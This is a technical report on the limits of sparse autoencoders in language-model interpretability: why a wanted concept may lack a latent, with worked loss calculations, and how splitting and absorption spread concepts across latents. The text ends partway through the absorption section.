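# Limits of sparse autoencoders: why a wanted feature may not appear, and why editing activations is not rewriting weights

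## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what counts as finding a feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to decompose the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers that the language model computed while processing some text and rebuilds nearly the same vector as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a set of thousands or millions. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a city, a language or a bug in a program. This is why SAEs became a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use them to look for concepts inside a model, and sometimes to change how the model behaves.

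### Weights and activations

An SAE works with a language model's activations, not its weights. The weights are the model's stored parameters. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that every step of training adjusts millions or billions of them. After training, they stay the same for every input until someone changes them. The activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights when it processes a particular text.

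When Gemma 2 2B, a small open transformer from Google, processes the token "Gate" in "the Golden Gate Bridge" (a token is a word or a piece of one), it first looks up a stored vector of 2,304 numbers for that token. The vector then passes through 26 layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then an MLP block (two stored matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them) processes the result. Each block adds its output to the vector, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by another stored matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

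In "Gate 14 is now boarding", the model's weights are the same as before, but after a few layers the vector for "Gate" is different because the attention blocks used different neighbouring words. An SAE works on these vectors, called activations, usually at one chosen layer. To train it, researchers run a large amount of text through a trained model and collect the activations, without changing the model.

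### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is no reason to expect each of the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream to stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could multiply every vector by an invertible matrix, reverse the change in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with entirely different coordinates. There is more reason to expect each neuron inside the MLP blocks to stand for one thing, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Even so, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

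The usual explanation is superposition. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the concept is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in that direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap slightly.

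Elhage and colleagues showed this in toy networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so a feature at full strength also registers as its neighbour at about 31% strength. This interference does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

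Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction thus favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

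### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a great many, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes one number for each of its units, or latents:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

Here x is the activation vector, w_i a learned vector of the same length, b_i a learned offset, and ReLU a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

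x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each latent has a decoder direction d_i, which it adds to the sum in proportion to its own activation, and b is a constant vector. There are many more latents than dimensions: Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 for Gemma 2 2B, which is 32 per dimension. Training adjusts all these parameters to make the following loss small, on average over the collected activations:

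‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The squared error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes latent activity, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses, and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Without a sparsity penalty the problem would have no unique solution, because there are more directions than dimensions and they can combine to produce the same vector in infinitely many ways. The directions also need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

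This made-up example of the arithmetic has three dimensions and four latents. Let x = (3, 2, 0.1), b = 0, and w_i = d_i for each i.

| Latent | d_i | w_i·x | b_i | f_i(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.72 | −2.0 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and the reconstruction is 2.8 d_1 + 1.8 d_2 = (2.8, 1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.09. With λ = 0.1, the activity penalty is 0.46, so the loss is 0.55. Latent 4's direction overlaps with that of latent 1, so it gets a score of 1.72 from interference alone, and only its large negative offset keeps it inactive. With an offset of zero, it would fire, worsen the reconstruction and raise the loss to about 3.5, so training would push the offset down.

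The active latents come out at 2.8 and 1.8 where 3 and 2 would have been right. Charging for activity shrinks every activation a little, and several variants of the SAE try to get sparsity by other means:

- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted at OpenAI, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. (In the example, k = 2 without offsets gives (3, 2, 0), with an error of 0.01.)
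- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports, tokens that carry little information use fewer latents.
- JumpReLU lets a value through unchanged if it reaches a threshold, and otherwise returns zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation by itself.

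### From sparse coding to production models

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) traces the idea to the sparse coding of Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 modelled data as sparse sums of hidden components. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues applied it to small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, did the same that year. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely. Whether this would work on a large model remained an open question until May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Fewer than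 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A month later Gao and colleagues described an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

Most of these latents did not duplicate individual neurons in the model. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with the activity of any neuron in an earlier layer.

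### Concept, feature, latent

This report distinguishes concepts, features and latents. A concept is what a person wants to find or change, such as "London borough" or "formal tone". A feature is the model's own representation of a concept, usually assumed to be a direction. A latent is one unit of the SAE, and its decoder direction is at best an estimate of a feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) separates feature from latent in a similar way, but usage varies a good deal. Templeton and colleagues call the SAE's units "features", as does *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts.

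"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining a feature as a property that people can understand, because a network may well use properties that nobody understands yet. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Some features may not be single directions, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites work on interpretable features with a more complicated geometry. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so any claim to have found a feature rests on indirect tests.

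### What "finding" can mean

Someone who says that an SAE "has a feature for" the Golden Gate Bridge may mean that a latent's description matches the concept, that a latent fires whenever the text is about the bridge and at no other time, or that changing a latent changes the model's output about the bridge. These claims need different evidence, and a latent can satisfy one but not another.

To describe a latent, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly, and a person or a language model writes down what they have in common. For one latent in the 34-million-latent dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other tourist sights. A description can fit the examples and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fired at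 the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated grader gave a high score to the explanation that it fires on every "stop", because that explanation covered all the cases where the unit was active. Someone looking for a "stop" feature would match that description to a unit that does not fire on most uses of the word.

A stricter requirement is that a latent fire on all texts about its concept and only on those. One can check that it fires *only* on its concept by grading the texts on which it is active, and Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus do so for about a thousand activations per latent. Checking that it fires on *all* such texts is harder because it first requires an unbiased supply of them. For this, they did only a spot check, in which the bridge latent fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

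Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, later automated this second check. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. Among 1,347 latents with near-perfect interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages does not explain these failures, since human judges found 79% of the non-activating passages indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of the activating ones. The 82 latents are only about 6% of those tested, but the study had already filtered out about four fifths of the latents it sampled, which Tian and colleagues say may have favoured simpler ones. The test is also lenient because it compares a latent only with its own examples. A latent that fires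 reliably on suspension bridges would pass, but would be of little use to someone looking for a latent for bridges in general. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make the general point formally: matching each concept to the latent that best captures it can give different pairs from matching each latent to the concept that best describes it.

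A latent that detects a concept won't necessarily make the model express it, because an SAE's training doesn't take into account how a direction affects later layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two contrasting latents from Gemma 2. One fires on the word "primary", and its decoder direction also points towards that word in the model's vocabulary, so it looks like a clear success. Turning it up moderately had no relevant effect, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other latent's direction points towards "hair", although the tokens on which it fires most strongly don't include that word. Turning it up produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Across 100 randomly chosen latents per layer, those that mirror their input were typical of early layers, those that drive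 the output were typical of late layers, and few did both well.

One latent that does better, found in Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, fires on misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid arguments, but not on typos in English prose. Clamping it (holding it at a chosen value while the model runs) at a high value made the model report an error in correct code. Clamping it at a strongly negative value made the model respond to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the bug. These results support describing it as a latent for coding errors and show that it affects the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues did not establish whether it fires on every kind of coding error, and they suspected that many other latents are also involved.

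The training loss has no term for the concept someone hopes to find, so the trained dictionary may contain no latent for it. An SAE is used to read and edit activations, which the model computes anew for every input, so turning a latent up or down doesn't change the stored weights.

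## Why does training not guarantee that a wanted feature appears?

The training loss has no term for "London borough" or any other concept, so there is no way to request a latent for one. Training adjusts the dictionary to lower the loss. A concept gets its own latent only if this lowers the loss more than other uses of the latent would, and only if training arrives at such a dictionary.

### How much a latent lowers the loss

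In a simple case one can work out exactly what a latent is worth. Suppose the model represents a concept as a direction at right angles to everything else in the dictionary. The concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, and when it is present the activation extends a distance a in that direction. Without a latent for the concept, the reconstruction misses this part completely, which adds a² to the squared error each time. With a latent of strength f, the concept instead costs

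(a − f)² + λf

where (a − f)² is the remaining error and λf the activity penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − f) + λ = 0, so the best strength is f = a − λ/2. (This is the shrinkage mentioned earlier.) The cost is then λa − λ²/4, and the saving per occurrence is

a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²

When a is above λ/2, the latent lowers the average loss per token by p(a − λ/2)². Otherwise, the best strength is zero and the latent does not lower the loss, however common the concept is.

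If a = 2 and λ = 1, the best strength is 1.5, which lowers the loss per occurrence from 4 to 1.75, a reduction of 2.25. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the average reduction per token is 2.25 × 10⁻⁹. A latent that slightly improves the reconstruction of something common, lowering the loss by 0.01 on one token in a thousand, gives an average reduction of 10⁻⁵, over 4,000 times more. If there is room for only one of them, the dictionary with the lower loss leaves out the rare concept. The concept's importance to people makes no difference, because p and a are the only properties of the concept in the formula.

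Training also has few examples of a rare concept to learn from. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors for their one-layer model. A concept that occurs once in a billion vectors would appear about eight times in that data.

The right angle assumed in this calculation favours learning a separate latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Suppose such a pair already reproduces all of the city's vector except a piece of length 0.6. Adding a latent for that piece reduces the loss by only (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 per occurrence, compared with 2.25 for the isolated concept. A single latent for the whole city could also reduce the activity penalty by replacing the pair, but the pair has already removed most of the error.

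TopK SAEs have no λ, but the result is similar. Whenever the concept occurs, its latent has to take one of the k places. If it displaces a latent of strength s that is also at right angles to the rest, the average loss falls by p(a² − s²), which is again tiny when p is tiny.

### The missing London boroughs

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked how many concepts their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then described each latent based on the texts that activate it, and a human judge decided whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely have counted, while "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have.

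Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million latents. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found.

The true share could be higher, because the search would miss a borough latent that ranked sixth or fired on an earlier token. It could also be lower, because a latent whose description fits a borough may not fire on every mention of it. Some boroughs may have no feature of their own in the middle layer, where the model may instead represent them by combining more general features. The model could list the boroughs whether or not each had its own feature there.

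Concepts that occur more often in the training data are more likely to have a latent. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely did not. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was similar across the categories. In each SAE, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

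| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | A concept is more likely than not to have a latent if it occurs at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once per million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

The formula above predicts roughly this result. If most concepts have similar strength, ranking them by p(a − λ/2)² is the same as ranking them by frequency, and a dictionary with N working latents covers the N most frequent ones. The cut-off would fall in proportion to 1/N if frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common one. Templeton and colleagues suggest the link to Zipf's law only as speculation.

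Dead latents reduce the benefit of a larger dictionary. The largest of the three had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive ones. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. A working latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in such a sample, so some of the "dead" latents may just be very specialised. These probably don't account for most of the 65% counted as dead, since dead latents are common in small dictionaries as well. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE with 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small, and 71% of them had not fired during the last 50,000 training steps.

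### Larger dictionaries and different text

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a given concept, but rare concepts require very large dictionaries and far more compute. By the rule in the table, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion alive latents. Templeton and colleagues add that if a feature must occur some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. If the share of dead latents stays the same, going from 12 million alive latents to a billion multiplies both numbers by about 83, and compute by about 7,000.

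Only some of the latents added in a larger dictionary represent new concepts. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each for a narrower aspect of the city. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found no nearby counterpart to these in the smallest.

Changing the training text can raise the odds with fewer resources. The p in the formula is the concept's frequency in the SAE's training text, which the researcher can choose. Someone interested in London boroughs could collect activations on council minutes and local news. If this raised the frequency of a concept from one in a billion tokens to one in ten thousand, the saving in the example would rise from 2.25 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, well above the 10⁻⁵ for the competing latent. However, concepts that are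 rarer in the new text become less likely to get a latent, so the dictionary is less useful for other purposes.

An SAE cannot find a feature that the language model never learned, whatever text the SAE is trained on. This complicates the frequency results, because the SAEs' training text closely resembled the text on which Anthropic had trained Sonnet, so an element that was rare in one was rare in the other. A rare element's latent may be missing because the SAE saw too few examples, which training the SAE on more chemistry texts would fix. It may also be missing because Sonnet saw too few examples and represents the element only weakly, and then more texts for the SAE would not help. Templeton and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

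### Equally good solutions and dead ends

A concept can be common and strongly represented and still have no latent. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies an idealised case in which every activation is a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a strength that is usually zero and never negative. If the features are sparse enough that they almost never occur together, the reconstruction error is essentially zero whenever the SAE reproduces each feature's direction when that feature occurs alone. With more latents than features, many dictionaries meet this condition, including some in which no latent matches any feature.

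In two dimensions, it is easy to construct a dictionary that reconstructs every input perfectly without a latent for either feature. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the SAE have four ReLU latents with directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and their opposites. When the first feature is present, the latents (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are both active at 0.71, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). The other feature works the same way. Each latent is 45 degrees from the nearest feature, yet there is no reconstruction error. Rotating all four latents together by any other angle would not introduce one.

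The activity penalty would count against this dictionary, because its two active latents add 1.41λ to the loss, while one latent along the feature would add λ. Tang and colleagues leave the penalty out of their main analysis, where sparsity comes from the activation function alone, so their result understates how much training constrains the dictionary in an SAE that has the penalty. But the penalty favours the dictionary with the least total activity, which is the model's own set of features only if those features are also the sparsest way to describe the activations. That condition often fails for concepts nested inside broader ones.

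Training can also get stuck at a dictionary that is worse than another. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and a TopK SAE that has two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. One latent responds equally to both features and always reconstructs (0.5, 0.5), while the other never fires. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, or 1 in total, whereas a dictionary with one latent per feature would have no error. Yet every derivative of the loss is zero, because the working latent is already the best compromise between the two features and the dead one receives no correction while it is inactive. They prove that if an encoder could divide the features among latents in a way that leaves at least one latent with several features, a stopping point of this kind exists for that division. They do not show how often training ends up at one.

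The usual remedy for dead latents is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used. The researcher periodically restarts the dead latents in directions that the SAE currently reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues add a loss term that keeps training dead latents. Tang and colleagues tested resampling on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with 131,072 latents and 30,000 training steps. Resampling after 5,000 steps gave a lower final loss than training without it. With more working latents, the SAE can represent more rare concepts, but a restarted latent is pointed where the error is largest, which may have nothing to do with the wanted concept.

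### Right directions, wrong strengths

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if training finds the best possible dictionary for a simplified SAE. This SAE has no offsets or activity penalty, and it uses the same vector to detect a feature and to rebuild it. The analysis assumes that the features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Under these assumptions, one of the best possible dictionaries consists of exactly the true feature directions, but the latents still get the features' strengths wrong.

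In one example, three features share two dimensions. One has a dimension to itself and a strength of 0.5. The other two, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, point in opposite directions along the second dimension and nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The latents for the features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, respectively. The strongest feature therefore appears weaker than the weakest one, and the feature with strength 0.8 disappears. In another example, three features lie at 120 degrees to each other with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and their latents are 0.3, 0 and 0.

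The reconstruction in the opposite-pair example is already perfect, so more training would not correct the strengths. This may not be a failure of the SAE, though, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation as 1.0 and 0.8. Neither another method nor the model's later layers could recover the difference from that vector.

Cui and colleagues also prove that the best dictionary recovers the features' directions and strengths as the features become so sparse that at most one is active at a time. If there are exactly as many latents as features, this dictionary is unique except for the order of its latents. The guarantee would cover a wanted concept as long as the concept is one of the model's features. But it requires training to reach the optimum, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. The sparsity assumption also looks far from realistic,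 since the SAE that O'Neill and Klindt trained on GPT-2 had about 40 latents active on an average token.

Cui and colleagues conclude that fully separating features is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity, but this is too pessimistic for someone who only wants a usable latent to exist. Their definition of recovery requires every feature's strength to be exactly right, and their SAE lacks the offsets that ordinary SAEs use to suppress interference. Tang and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered about 85% of the directions in artificial data with about ten features active at once, which is well outside the conditions of Cui and colleagues' theorem.

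As a remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the error in each dimension of the loss, giving less weight to dimensions in which more features interfere. They can't observe this interference in real models, so they use variance as a stand-in and give high-variance dimensions more weight. When a language model predicted each latent's activity from its description, the weighting raised average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The gain ranged from 0.8 to 6.9 points across Pythia's twelve layers.

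That improvement means descriptions fit latents better, but it does not show that the dictionary covers more concepts. Reweighting could even make a latent for a particular concept less likely to appear. If a dimension has weight γ, missing a feature of strength a along it adds γ²a² to the error instead of a². Halving the weight therefore cuts the error reduction from a latent for that feature to a quarter. The method helps some features and hurts others, and someone looking for a concept doesn't know in advance which will happen to it.

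### What the encoder cannot compute

Good decoder directions are of little use if the encoder activates the wrong latents. The encoder activates latent i only when w_i·x + b_i exceeds zero. It doesn't compare combinations of latents to see which fits x best.

In the previous section's worked example, latent 4 had the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) and an offset of −2. The offset kept it silent on x = (3, 2, 0.1), where interference gave it a score of 1.72. Now suppose the activation is (0.9, 0, −1.2), which is 1.5 times latent 4's direction. The best sparse description uses only latent 4, but latent 4 scores just 1.5, so it stays silent and latent 1 fires instead. An offset small enough to let latent 4 fire here would also make it fire wrongly on (3, 2, 0.1). In three dimensions, changing the encoder vector to (0, 0, −1) solves this, because latent 4 then scores 1.2 on the new activation and −0.1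 on (3, 2, 0.1).

O'Neill and Klindt prove that when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together, no choice of encoder vectors recovers the true feature strengths for every input. The proof starts from the fact that the encoder computes the scores of all N latents from an activation with only M numbers, so the scores can vary in at most M independent ways, while the true strengths vary in N. The nonlinear function that follows cannot fully make up the difference. A slower method could recover the strengths in principle, because the theorem covers only cases where recovery is possible according to the theory of compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements).

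Training adjusts a latent's decoder direction according to the inputs on which the latent fires, so the encoder affects which features appear in the dictionary. O'Neill and Klindt compared ordinary SAEs with a version that uses an MLP as the encoder and with sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of latents separately for each input. On small artificial datasets, both alternatives learned directions that matched the true ones about 10% better than those of ordinary SAEs.

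They also trained an SAE with the MLP encoder and an ordinary SAE on 406 million tokens using GPT-2. Both had about 40 active latents per token. The MLP SAE left 5.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary SAE, and 66% of its latents were dead, compared with 71%. In a sample of 200 latents from each, the descriptions predicted when a latent fires about equally well.

Some researchers avoid stronger encoders because they might pick out concepts that the language model does not use. O'Neill and Klindt think this may be overcautious, since the activations already result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. Their comparison of descriptions does not show whether the model uses the concepts, because a concept can be easy to describe and still have no effect on the model's output. The GPT-2 results suggest that a stronger encoder would slightly raise the odds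 of finding a given concept.

### Concepts of the wrong shape

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) looks at concepts that are not single directions, and finds that the type of SAE determines which of them a latent can capture. A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which it fires. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. In TopK SAEs, whether a latent fires also depends on how active the other latents are. This makes receptive fields more flexible, but they work best when concepts lie at different angles from the origin and all need the same number of latents.

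Some concepts in language models do not fit these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in two dimensions, and features that depend on the activation vector's length as well as its direction.

Researchers tested the effect of separability by training SAEs on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, some close to the origin and some further out. They scored each latent on how well it picks out one cluster, with a score of 1 meaning that it fires on every point in the cluster and no others. Latents in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. A boundary with the inner cluster on its active side also has parts of other clusters on that side. TopK SAEs did rather poorly on both inner and outer clusters.

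Another experiment used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other SAE types adapted the number of active latents to each cluster. A single k is therefore likely to be too small for some concepts and larger than necessary for others.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE for data of this kind. Each latent has a reference point, and the latents whose reference points are closest to the activation become active, with strengths that add up to one. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. In a test on activations from the image model DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents matched the ten image classes more closely than the other SAEs' best latents did, and perfectly matched a few classes, such as French horns and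 gas pumps.

The only language model in the experiments was a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar. The experiments also concentrated on concepts that exclude each other, such as whether a picture shows a French horn or a gas pump. It is unclear how well reference points would handle concepts that occur together, as in a sentence that is about a London borough, formal in tone and critical of housing policy. Hindupur and colleagues do not present SpaDE as the best choice for every purpose. They think the architecture should be chosen to suit the geometry of the concepts, which is difficult for someone who has yet to find the concept. Training several types of SAE on the same activations can help, because one type may find a concept that another misses.

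### Putting the concept into the loss

The remedies so far make the dictionary larger or better in general. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty for a specific wanted concept to the loss. The researcher collects examples of the concept, averages the model's activations on them and scales the average to length one to get an anchor direction. The penalty grows with the squared distance between this anchor and both the encoder vector and the decoder direction of one chosen latent. Researchers can anchor one latent for each set of examples they have and leave the rest to ordinary training.

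Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether anchoring some latents helps an SAE find other features. In their artificial data, the effect on features without an anchor was small. Anchoring raised the share of these features recovered from 84.9% to 87.6% for a TopK SAE and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none with or without anchoring, where recovery required a cosine of at least 0.95 between the latent and the feature.

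The effect was larger on image data. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, for the thousand ImageNet categories. Nobody knows CLIP's true features, so they used the average vector of each category instead. Without anchoring, no category had a latent that met the 0.95 standard, but with 30 anchors, about 24% did. The anchored categories are only 3% of the total, so most of the matches must involve other categories. Some of these matches may occur because categories are similar. If two breeds of dog have nearly the same average vector, a latent anchored to one will also match the other.

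For the anchored concept, the method comes as close to a guarantee as any of these remedies. A large enough weight on the penalty will produce a latent close to the anchor direction, however rare the concept is in the training text. But the anchor may not be the model's own feature for the concept. An average over texts about London boroughs also includes whatever else those texts share, such as British spelling or a journalistic style, and if the model represents boroughs as a curved or many-dimensional structure, no single direction will capture it. Anchoring also requires labelled examples, so it can't help with concepts that nobody has thought of, and someone who has such examples could train a linear probe without using an SAE.

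## Where does a concept go if it has no latent of its own?

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, including those for which researchers found no latent. Templeton and colleagues note that an SAE's reconstruction can contain a concept that has no latent, because several related latents may specify it together. More specific latents may also have absorbed the concept, an SAE trained from a different starting point may have a latent for it, or the concept may sit in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. How to look for the concept depends on which of these is true.

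### Several latents instead of one

In the earlier example of New York City, the latent for "large non-capital city" would also fire on Los Angeles, and the one for "in New York state" would also fire on Albany. If each has a strength of 1 when active, their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both fire, so a threshold on the sum would detect the combination. But someone reading the latents' descriptions one at a time would not find New York City among them, and turning both latents down would also affect how the model handles Los Angeles and Albany. The combination also doesn't identify New York City exactly, since Buffalo is another fairly large non-capital city in New York state.

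In feature splitting, a concept with one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower latents in a larger one. The San Francisco latent, for example, became eleven. This is easier to deal with than a combination because each narrow latent's description still points to the concept. However, finding all of them is difficult because each covers only some of the cases.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting using the first letter of a word, a concept with known answers. They picked the k latents that best predict a given letter and trained a linear classifier on those alone. If an additional latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. F1 combines precision, the share of the tokens a classifier picks that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct tokens that it picks. It is 1 only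 if both are 1. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the letter L had separate latents for capital and lowercase, and a classifier using both was clearly better than one using either alone. The letter N showed no such improvement. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active latents per token.

Splitting has no obvious stopping point. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent. Chanin and colleagues describe the reverse process in work on "meta-SAEs", where researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and broke an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Whether Einstein has its own latent or is a combination of latents therefore depends partly on the dictionary's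 size, and both descriptions can be correct.

Ordinary SAEs may use some of their latents for fine distinctions that improve the reconstruction but have little effect on the language model's predictions. Braun and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained "end-to-end" SAEs on GPT-2 Small, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. For the same loss of performance, an ordinary SAE had 69 latents active per token and an end-to-end one had 28. The end-to-end SAE's directions were also less tightly clustered, with an average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour that was 0.17 lower. Similar directions are only a rough sign of splitting, however.

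### Absorption

A general latent can also exist but fail to fire on some of its cases. The word "lion", for example, always starts with L. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" as the direction (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1), each with strength 1. The activation is then (1, 0) for "lamp" and (1, 1) for "lion".

An SAE with one latent for each feature reproduces both words perfectly. So does an SAE whose "lion" latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two features. At a strength of 1.41, this latent alone reproduces (1, 1).

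| Word and dictionary | "Starts with L" latent | "Lion" latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp", either dictionary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "lion", separate latents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "lion", merged latent | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

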